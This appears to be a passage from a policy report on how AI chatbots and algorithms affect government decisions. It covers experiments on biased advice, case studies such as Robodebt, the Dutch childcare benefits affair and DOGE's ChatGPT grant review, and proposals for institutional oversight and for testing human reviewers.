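| Anchoring | How far a random number shifted the median guess of daily births in the US | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

The anchoring result may show only that the chatbot could give the approximate number of babies born each day. The other two results are more relevant to government, where officials often defend a failing project because of what it has already cost, or abandon a sound policy after one bad result.

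In a fourth test, the chatbot made things worse. Some people choosing a magazine subscription saw an extra option that was plainly a bad deal, a trick sellers use to make the expensive option look attractive. The chatbot identified the trick but still recommended the expensive option. The trick had not worked on people without a chatbot.

Of the people who started, 70 percent of those who had to use the chatbot finished, compared with 94 percent of those without it, so the remaining groups may have differed in patience or interest. When BIT took the chatbot away and gave people similar problems, those who had used it no longer did better than the rest.

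*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday public service. It gave 45 difficult questions about food benefit rules to 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for those benefits. Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49 percent correctly. The others saw suggestions that looked like a chatbot's, and the researchers controlled how many were right. When at least 96 percent were right, caseworkers answered 76 percent correctly, though they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. When only 53 to 73 percent were right, caseworkers answered 57 percent correctly.

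Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where they cut it by two thirds. Besides rejecting good advice, the caseworkers accepted bad advice on questions their colleagues could usually answer alone. Each question had one correct answer, unlike most policy questions.

### When many officials ask the same model

Ministries rely on colleagues to notice what one person has missed, which works less well if they all consult the same chatbot. A director who hears the same conclusion from five analysts may treat it as five opinions when it is closer to one. Statisticians can express this loss with a formula. If the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging the estimates of *n* analysts is worth as much as averaging

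*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, five analysts are worth about 3.6 independent ones. If a shared chatbot raised the correlation to 0.8, they would be worth about 1.2. These correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones in a government office.

The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which may help each person see the other side. But when all the members of a team move closer together, they have fewer disagreements that could lead them to notice something the chatbot left out.

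Switching between chatbots may not help if they all give the same answer. In April 2025, observers noticed that new US tariffs seemed to follow a simple formula that several chatbots produced when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch cites the case but accepts that nobody can prove officials got the formula from a chatbot. The chatbots' answers also included warnings that the formula was simplistic and risky, so if officials used it, they ignored part of the advice.

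### The hopeful case: hearing more citizens

AI can also bring more views into a decision. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a disputed land-use plan. Weinberg argues that a city government could not previously have handled so many responses in such detail. California used similar tools to consult residents on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Other software translates contributions, explains technical documents in plain language, or maps where large groups of people agree.

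The summaries can go wrong in the same way as a minister's briefing. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold those 200 into a general "community impact" category or drop them. AI summaries also tend to make people sound more united than they are.

Citizens know what they wrote, so they can check a tool's reading of their comments more easily than the minister can. Weinberg proposes showing participants how the system classified their contributions and letting them object. Governments should also test whether a tool preserves minority views about as well as human summarisers do, and reject it if it does not. The examples show that governments can process far more comments with AI, but not that they made better decisions as a result. According to Weinberg, early evidence is mixed on whether such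 tools bring in more excluded groups.

### Which safeguards might work

Government guidance usually tells officials to check a chatbot's output for errors and discrimination. These checks are necessary because chatbots sometimes invent facts. However, AlgorithmWatch objects that the checks miss text that is accurate but skewed. Researchers and public bodies have proposed several other safeguards.

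Officials can ask a chatbot the same question in several ways, or ask several models. Germany's federal guidelines recommend trying several prompts, which should expose answers that depend on wording. Officials can sometimes prevent the problem by standardizing the wording. When Zhang and colleagues restated every probability in one standard form before asking for advice, the share of recommendations that changed with the framing fell from 34 to 7 percent. A ministry could require its briefings to give both the chance of success and the chance of failure, which would probably help human readers too.

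Asking several models is a less reliable protection against omissions when the models share blind spots. Suppose each of three models has a 20 percent chance of omitting a good option. If their omissions are independent, all three will omit it less than 1 percent of the time. If they were trained on the same material and have the same blind spot, all three could omit it 20 percent of the time. An official who collects several answers can also choose the one they like best.

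Another proposal is to record prompts and mark which parts of a document came from a chatbot. Carvão and colleagues want agencies to note the model and version as well. A reviewer could then see that the adviser had asked only about costs, which the finished briefing would not reveal. An auditor could also compare many officials' prompts and look for convergence, which a reviewer of a single document cannot detect. A label that says only "AI-assisted" allows neither check. But records help only if someone reads them, and officials who expect their half-formed ideas to become public may move to private accounts. A rule limited to official use could easily miss the most important conversations, as the German ministry's answer about Wildberger shows.

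Assigned dissent means giving someone the job of arguing against the emerging conclusion, as intelligence agencies do with devil's advocates. It could restore some of the disagreement that a shared chatbot removes, if the dissenter does not start by asking the same chatbot for objections. In the maternity case, a dissenter who began by phoning a rural midwife would probably learn about travel times. A chatbot that challenges its user may be a weaker substitute. One version of BIT's chatbot did not give people an answer but encouraged them to reflect. It made their moral judgements more consistent, but it reduced outcome bias less than direct advice did and did not significantly reduce the sunk cost error. More than a third of those assigned to it dropped out.

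Officials could also outline their own options before they open the chatbot, which protects ideas they would have had themselves. They can still be influenced, as participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment drafted a budget first and still moved towards the chatbot's politics. Officials should probably keep the outline out of their first prompt, because the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the leaning the user had revealed.

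Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) add in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* that a named person should answer for each decision a model contributes to, and that institutions should stay able to do the work without the model. They do not test these principles, but BIT found that the chatbot's benefits disappeared once people no longer had it, which supports the second principle. Training may also help. Some of Fisher and colleagues' results suggest that people who said they knew more about AI were less affected by the slanted chatbots, but this evidence is weak, and such people may differ in other ways.

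None of these experiments tested a safeguard on ministers, their close advisers or senior civil servants. Most participants were members of the public recruited online, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles gave advice but did not decide claims. Senior officials may be harder to sway, because they know their subject and hear from rival advisers. But they may also be easier to sway, because they have little time and often read text that several people have edited, so they may not know that a chatbot wrote the first draft.

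A ministry could use its routine briefings to test how the timing of chatbot advice affects what teams overlook. It could randomly assign teams to write an outline either before or after consulting a chatbot. Outside specialists, without knowing which order each team had followed, could then list the options and objections missing from each briefing.

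## Public inquiries and court cases after failures

Judges and commissions of inquiry can make officials hand over emails and testify under oath, so they often learn things that experiments and agency records leave out, such as the exact wording of a prompt or what a minister knew when approving a scheme. Five well-documented cases, two of them involving chatbots, help to explain how joint decisions go wrong. They cannot show how often this happens, because governments do not hold inquiries into tools that worked, and many smaller failures never reach a court.

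### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. About 583,000 households received it, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The tax authority's benefits office paid the money in advance and reclaimed any overpayment later. A risk model treated some parents unfairly. Separately, harsh recovery rules pushed many families into debt.

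The office built the model to score applications for rent and childcare benefits, and staff manually examined those the model selected. According to a report published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate, the employee's conclusion determined whether the office paid the amount requested or an adjusted one. However, Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff did not learn why an application had received a high score, so they had little idea what to check.

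One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. In a letter published in the government gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, a minister noted that a second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality. Someone who moved to the Netherlands as an adult has a newer number than someone of the same age who was born there, so removing the first indicator would not have stopped the model from treating immigrants differently. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021, it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other violations, including keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities.

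The recovery rules did not depend on the model. If a parent owed €2,000 of a €10,000 annual childcare bill but could document paying only €1,500, the office could reclaim the whole €8,000 benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Staff also stopped payments to whole groups of families because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud.

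The two problems overlapped because the office also added the model's scores to some of its fraud investigations, as the minister disclosed in the letter. But even with a fairer model, the parents it selected would still have faced an office that could demand everything back over a small gap in their paperwork. Under milder rules, a parent the model wrongly selected would have faced an unnecessary check and perhaps a small bill.

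The office had several warnings. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers did not follow her advice. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of a parliamentary committee of inquiry, blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government offered each affected parent at least €30,000. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

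### Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined a programme from which Australia's government had deliberately removed most human checking. The programme sought to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights.

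Averaging goes wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of full-time work, then studies for six months and truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden earnings while claiming. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the commission, points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

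Before the scheme, staff usually investigated a mismatch themselves, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services wrote to the person asking them to explain it. If they did not, the software could calculate a debt from the average. Many people had to look for payslips several years old. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the total at A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

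Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, reports that the Department of Social Services repeatedly raised the need to change the law in January and February 2015. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possible need. The proposal later sent to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the commission found the proposal misleading. Morrison has rejected the commission's criticisms of him.

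Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual cases. The department did not appeal, so the question did not reach the tribunal's upper level, which publishes its rulings. Claimants who won avoided their debts, but the software kept making the same error for others. Extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) show that the commission also criticised bodies that should have caught the problem, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office.

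The commission concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". According to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*, the commission made 57 recommendations and included a sealed chapter naming the people it was referring for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department, had broken the public service's code of conduct. The government refunded the debts, paid A$112 million in compensation under a first settlement, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

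### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help with tasks such as dressing and bathing the state would pay for. The help went to elderly and disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. From January 2016, an algorithm calculated the hours from the answers to an assessment, and nurses could no longer raise a result they thought too low. A group of recipients claimed that the change had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

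The state had a reason for taking away the nurses' discretion. Its own chronology, the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, says the federal agency overseeing Medicaid approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that when the state later lost in court, a federal official emailed to say it could not go back to nurses' discretion. Many laws on algorithmic advice require human discretion, but here a regulator forbade it as too subjective. Fixed rules can protect people from inconsistent or prejudiced staff, but in Arkansas they also prevented a nurse from correcting an obvious mistake. Evidence in the lawsuit showed that the software had miscoded cerebral palsy, and the error mostly reduced the care hours of the people affected.

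The legal challenges concerned notice more than accuracy. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the department had not adequately told recipients how it was changing the calculation, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). A hearing officer had also reversed the cut to recipient Bradley Ledgerwood's hours. Neither decision made the department abandon the algorithm. In May 2018 state judge Wendell Griffen barred its use until the department had adopted the rule properly, with public notice. Griffen had to repeat the order a week later, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported, and then found the department in contempt for reintroducing the algorithm through an emergency rule.

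The state supreme court overturned the contempt finding in 2019. In a dissent quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Chief Justice Dan Kemp objected that the department had not shown that it ever asked the federal agency about another method. These rulings show that a court can stop a tool without deciding whether it is accurate, but an agency can sometimes meet the objection by adopting the same tool with better paperwork. The department later paid US$460,000 to settle another lawsuit over care cuts and promised changes to prevent improper cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

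### ChatGPT and the US humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, museums and archives in the United States. In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff rated grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. A 2026 opinion of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York describes what they did.

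Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had marked as unrelated to these subjects. The prompt asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required a yes or no with a reason, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI or know how the chatbot interpreted it, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to recover ancient Jewish writings from damaged manuscripts. The judge suspected that the chatbot was supplying the reasons it inferred the men wanted. The words "at all" also invited yes answers based on weak connections, because almost any work on history or culture has some relation to diversity.

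Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, did not know that a chatbot had written the reasons. In an email on 1 April 2025, he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then wrote the termination notices, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency.

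ChatGPT seems mainly to have given DOGE a quick written reason for cancelling each grant, including many that NEH's own staff had found unobjectionable. DOGE probably had little need for a chatbot to choose the grants, because it meant to cancel nearly all of them. It listed about 1,477 for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE rubber-stamped the chatbot's outputs, which may overstate ChatGPT's part.

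The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. Judge Colleen McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", in a passage quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the grant terminations had no legal basis and violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). Kornfield notes in *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* that it does not require immediate payment. In November the US Supreme Court left in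 place a ruling in a separate case that, for now, protects US$59 million in grants from NEH and the National Science Foundation.

The grant holders learned how DOGE had made its choices only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

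### Copilot and a football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on the safety of sports events, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The group relied mainly on West Midlands Police, who described the supporters as unusually dangerous because of disorder at a match in Amsterdam a year earlier. A later police report to the group cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. The claim came from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot.

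The invented match did not cause the original ban. According to Cooke's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), the group imposed the ban on 16 October, and the match first appeared in a written report for its meeting on 24 October, when it reconsidered the ban after public criticism. But Copilot may have influenced the first decision through a police commander's letter of 10 October. The letter contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, and the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) says that some of them came from an AI search.

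People made many of the report's other mistakes. The report said that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers, a figure the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, that they had deployed 1,200. The report also accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into the river, but Dutch police described one incident, in which a Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal. Cooke attributed the report's slant to confirmation bias. The chatbot's answer fitted what officers already believed about the supporters, so they had little inclination to check it.

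These officers could easily have found the truth, unlike most people who review risk scores. Fixture lists are public, and the force had official Dutch reports on the events in Amsterdam. Its intelligence unit was responsible for validating such claims, but some of the material in the report never went through that unit. The chair of the advisory group had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The group did not challenge the police much, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

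Minutes quoted by The Jewish Chronicle record that the force had already written a policy on who could use Copilot and for what, and that training every officer would be very expensive. The policy did not prevent the employee's unauthorised search. Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee in December that the false match came from "social media scraping", and in January that the force did "not use AI". He corrected this six days later. The committee accepted that nobody had told Guildford about Copilot, although others in the force knew by then. It still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

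Guildford retired in January 2026. His temporary successor suspended the use of Copilot and ordered training, as The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination* reported. The ban on away supporters had already kept them out of the match and damaged the force's relations with Birmingham's Jewish community, whose local representatives the force had not consulted beforehand. In August the IOPC (2026), the police conduct watchdog, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It had not yet decided whether any of them had a case to answer.

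### Why human involvement did not prevent the harm

Automation bias explains only part of these failures. Robodebt often had no reviewer, Arkansas nurses could not change the hours, and DOGE overruled the official who objected. Dutch staff could correct an application, but the recovery rules limited what they could do for a parent with incomplete records. Only the Birmingham case closely resembles the problem that most experiments study, in which people accept a machine's false statement even though they have the power to reject it.

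The pressure in these cases came mostly from targets and deadlines, and none of the inquiries and rulings puts much weight on overloaded caseworkers. Robodebt was a budget measure, so the government was counting on the money it would recover. From 2013, the Dutch benefits office focused on preventing improper claims, according to another ministerial letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen. DOGE was working under an executive order that gave agencies 30 days to review their grants. Fox told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later admitted that this was untrue and only a tactic to speed things up. Giving reviewers more time per file in such conditions would help only if their managers would accept fewer debts or fewer cancellations.

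In most of these cases, the agency also left the people affected to find its mistakes. Dutch parents had to prove every payment, and Australians had to explain differences that the software had created. NEH's notices gave grant holders no reason specific to their projects, so they had nothing to rebut. This also hides errors from the agency, because people who lack records, time or a lawyer may pay without objecting, and a manager could mistake their silence for proof that the debts were correct.

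Staff usually passed on their doubts. Palmen's memo went to managers, Australia's social services department told its counterpart about the legal problem, and McDonald wrote directly to DOGE. In each case the recipients had a reason to continue. In the Birmingham case, however, the information did not reach the chief constable in time. A reporting channel would have helped him, but it would probably not have saved the humanities grants.

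Inquiries can make warnings look clearer than they were. Senior officials receive many objections, and most of the schemes people object to never become scandals. That excuse is weaker for Robodebt, where the responsible department itself questioned whether the scheme was legal. The police commanders have a stronger excuse because they had genuine intelligence that the match carried a high risk of disorder.

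### Who had control and who faced consequences

| Case | Who had most control | Consequences by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament and ministers, who set the rules; managers and courts, who applied them strictly | The cabinet resigned; the finance minister received a fine; the state compensated parents |
| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials who adopted averaging | Twelve officials broke the code of conduct; the commission made sealed referrals; the state refunded and compensated people |
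| Arkansas home care | The state department, within federal limits | Courts ordered the department to stop; it later settled another suit |
| Humanities grants | Two DOGE employees | The court barred the government from enforcing the terminations |
| Maccabi Tel Aviv ban | Senior police officers, and the advisory group that accepted their case | The chief constable retired; the watchdog is investigating five people |

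Frontline staff received less blame than one would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. The Dutch committee and the Australian commission focused on ministers, senior officials and institutions. This may be because these were national scandals, in which investigators had the time and powers to trace decisions to senior levels.

Institutions also faced heavier consequences than individuals did. The state pays fines and compensation from public money, including the taxes of the people it harmed. When a minister resigns, the managers who ran the scheme may keep their jobs. Still, rulings against institutions helped the affected people the most, because they stopped the cuts or restored the money.

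The humanities case shows why a signature is poor evidence of control. The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, which mattered because the law gives the agency's chair the power to end grants. The emails showed that McDonald had not made it. If the court had looked only at the notices, it would have seen a human official with full authority approving each termination.

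In the Birmingham case, the watchdog must still divide responsibility between the staff member who used the chatbot and those who relied on the result. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It also alleges that Guildford, the former chief constable, failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report, and that the officer who led its preparation failed to make sure it was accurate. The staff member and Guildford both face a possible finding of gross misconduct.

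## Oversight by institutions rather than by individual reviewers

In the Dutch benefits affair and Robodebt, ministers, managers and legislators made the most damaging choices before any file reached a reviewer. Institutional oversight applies to those earlier choices. An organisation or public body decides whether to use a tool, then tests, audits and monitors it, so the public does not depend only on officials checking individual cases.

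### Green's two-stage proposal

Green's survey found little evidence to support laws that require human review. Green therefore wants agencies to supply such evidence before they use a tool in high-stakes decisions. An agency would write a report justifying the tool and the planned form of human review, and the public or an elected body would then approve or reject it.

The agency's report must establish that an algorithm should be used in the decision. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate the tool is. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the tool. The more harm a mistake would do, the higher the standard the tool must meet. To show that a tool is trustworthy, the agency needs tests of its accuracy and fairness, a sound way to measure the outcome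 it predicts, and access to its code and training data.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people decide; the tool contributes if rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool decides | Mainly or only people decide; the tool contributes if rigorous research shows a benefit |

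Green therefore accepts nearly full automation of some routine decisions, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse.

If people will work with the tool, the report must also show that they can do so effectively. Developers would first watch laypeople use it in a laboratory, which is a quick way to find problems, and then repeat the experiment with practitioners. The agency could adopt the tool only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could do the checking expected of them. The housing benefit agency in the cleaner's case would have had to show that caseworkers with four minutes per file could spot misread back pay. The report must also include a monitoring plan, because officials may use the tool differently after a year.

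Green suggests two existing models for public approval. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city department that wants surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects, discuss it at an open council meeting and get the council's approval. US federal agencies publish proposed regulations, take public comments and explain how the final version responds to them, and courts can review whether they did so. The Cambridge model is stronger because elected councillors can refuse the technology, whereas a federal agency still makes the decision itself after taking comments.

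### Cost, delay and capture

Two rounds of experiments and a public hearing could be too expensive for a small county. Green limits the process to high-stakes tools, and agencies that buy the same product could share its accuracy tests. Tests of human review would be harder to share, because one county may give its staff four minutes per file and another twenty.

Delay is a more serious objection when the tool works. If Colorado's risk score protected children, as the trial there suggests, a year spent waiting for approval would have harmed some of them. An agency can reduce this harm by introducing a promising tool for a random half of cases and comparing outcomes with the other half.

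Frequent updates cause another delay. A council that approves a chatbot in January may find the agency using a different version by June. The council could instead approve a purpose and the minimum test results the tool must achieve. The agency would repeat the tests after each update and return to the council only if the tool failed them or its purpose changed.

Capture means that the people with an interest in a tool come to control its approval. The agency that wants the tool writes the report, the vendor holds much of the technical information, and organised groups are more likely than benefit claimants to attend the hearing. Independent testers and published results would help, but not much if elected politicians wanted a harmful tool, as Australian ministers wanted the savings from Robodebt. Green's outright bans and the courts offer some protection in that case. Nobody seems to have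 tested the whole proposal, so the evidence comes from instruments that resemble parts of it.

### Impact assessments

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points a project receives puts it on one of four levels, which determine the safeguards it needs, including the extent of human involvement. The department answers the questions at the start of design and again before launch, then publishes the final result. Under the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme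 or another named senior official is responsible.

The scoring has two odd features. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the fewest points, so not knowing about a risk lowers the risk score. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points also has its risk score cut by 15 percent. For example, a project with 90 risk points, or 53 percent, is on Level III, "high impact". If it also has 62 safeguard points, enough for the reduction, its score drops to 76.5, or 45 percent, which is Level II. In the directive's 2021 wording, only Levels III and IV require a human to make the final decision, so good answers about data quality and consultation could remove that requirement.

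Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that the only assessment submitted by then had come from the Treasury Board itself. The published assessments have since helped some outsiders. A report carried by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads them to learn how algorithms influence decisions about his clients, such as whether they can legally work. It is harder to find evidence that an assessment has led a department to abandon a bad tool.

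### Public registers

A register lists the AI tools a government uses, so outsiders know what to ask about. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that institutions use 86 percent of the systems internally, for efficiency. The entries describe the technology but obscure the discretion and training of the staff who work with it.

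According to Head Topics' *Ottawa Updates Federal AI Register Amid Union Training Concerns*, people who answered a government consultation in early 2026 similarly complained that departments had often left key fields in the register blank. They also said the label "AI-assisted" did not show whether a system recommended decisions or made them. The government has promised to release a second version of the register by the end of 2026 that uses this feedback, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026).

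*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) examines a Dutch city's register entry for Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. According to the entry, Avola decides nothing automatically and the caseworker has the final say. The researchers worked with eight people from the city government, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups, six of whom mapped the people and procedures on which this human check depends.

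The entry did not describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide. A caseworker short of time might hesitate to disagree with Avola if quality staff would then demand a written justification. The entry recorded only "Yes" for the assessments of Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment and learned that the city did not track error rates. City staff had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Complaints go back to the caseworker who handled the case, so a fault that affected a hundred applicants could look like a hundred separate disputes.

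The study identifies ways oversight could fail, but not how often it does. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment and did not measure how often caseworkers corrected Avola. Even so, an ombudsman would have found no figures to judge whether the human check worked. The city could add two fields to the entry, for the error rate and the date its reviewers were last tested.

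Registers may have more effect on the officials who fill them in. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research that called filling in a register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because it prompts an organisation to list its tools and check their risks.

### Which outputs reach a reviewer

Some agencies plan to have people check only the outputs an AI system is uncertain about. In November 2026, Yorke's *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* showed how much such a plan can depend on technical settings. Yorke took 1,200 questions to British prime ministers that human coders had already labelled, and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort them into 21 policy topics. Yorke used eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning.

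Every set-up matched the human coders on 68 to 70 percent of the questions, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have seen almost no difference. But the set-ups disagreed with one another on 24 percent of the questions, and they differed even more in how many outputs they would have sent to a person. If reviewers checked every label with a confidence score below 0.99, as Yorke supposed, they would have received between 0.9 and 41 percent of the outputs, or between 11 and about 490 labels, depending on the set-up. With the lowest figure, the labels that skipped review matched the human coders only 69 percent of the time, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed nearly all the errors because the software would not have shown them.

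Part of this gap may come from how Yorke's software extracted the scores. When the model reasoned before answering, the software may have taken the score from a point before the final label. An agency could make the same mistake, and would find it only by also checking some outputs above the threshold. The experiment covered one task and one model, and no reviewers took part.

The choice of test cases can also make a system look better. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, although no label had changed. An agency that gave a council only the higher figure would mislead it, even though the figure is correct.

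Yorke also examined 37 British and EU policy documents. They generally expect testing and oversight but leave public bodies and providers to choose many of the measures and thresholds. Yorke proposes a short assurance record that states:

- the intended use, and why errors matter
- the exact model version and settings
- the test cases, including any that the testers excluded
- overall accuracy and changes in individual results
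- the rule for sending outputs to a reviewer
- who is responsible, and what would trigger further action
- which properties nobody has tested.

Whether such records would lead to better decisions is unknown.

### Measuring the reviewers

A randomised trial before full launch gives the best evidence on whether people and a tool work well together. It can also prevent a mistake, as Peru's environmental agency learned when fewer cases were finished on time under automatic assignment. But a trial tests only one version of a tool with one group of staff, so agencies need cheaper checks afterwards.

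One such check is random re-review, in which a second official decides a random sample of cases again, ideally without seeing the tool's advice or the first decision. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food, has a version of this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors draw a random sample of households every month, re-examine their files and interview them again. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, the share of benefit money the state overpaid or underpaid. Random selection also finds mistakes that nobody suspected or appealed.

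The reviews alone have not kept errors down. Error rates rose substantially after the pandemic and generally remain above their earlier levels. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of its benefit costs. States have responded by improving training, instructions and computer systems, but some have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme. A penalty can therefore lead an agency to respond in ways that hurt the people it serves.

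Random samples contain few errors if the tool is accurate, so they reveal little about whether reviewers would notice one. A manager can test this by adding files with known mistakes to the queue. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60 percent, give or take about 14 percentage points. With 200 planted errors, the margin would be about 7 points. Airport security agencies do the same when they show X-ray screeners images of weapons that are not in the bag. The software fault in Allegheny County was an accidental test of this kind.

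Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the agency must remove the test files before they affect anyone. The test should also include correct outputs, because reviewers who reject everything would catch every planted error. Staff who know about the tests may pay more attention, which would improve their work but make the share of errors they catch a poor estimate of the share caught in an office without tests. Whether regular testing makes caseworkers better reviewers over the years is an open question.

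Override rates are easier to monitor because software can record them automatically, and a sudden fall may mean that staff have stopped checking. Green also recommends comparing overrides across racial groups. When a rate looks unusual, the agency can re-examine a sample of overrides to see whether they were right. If the agency checked 100 overrides by the reviewer in the earlier calculation, it would find about 56 mistakes.

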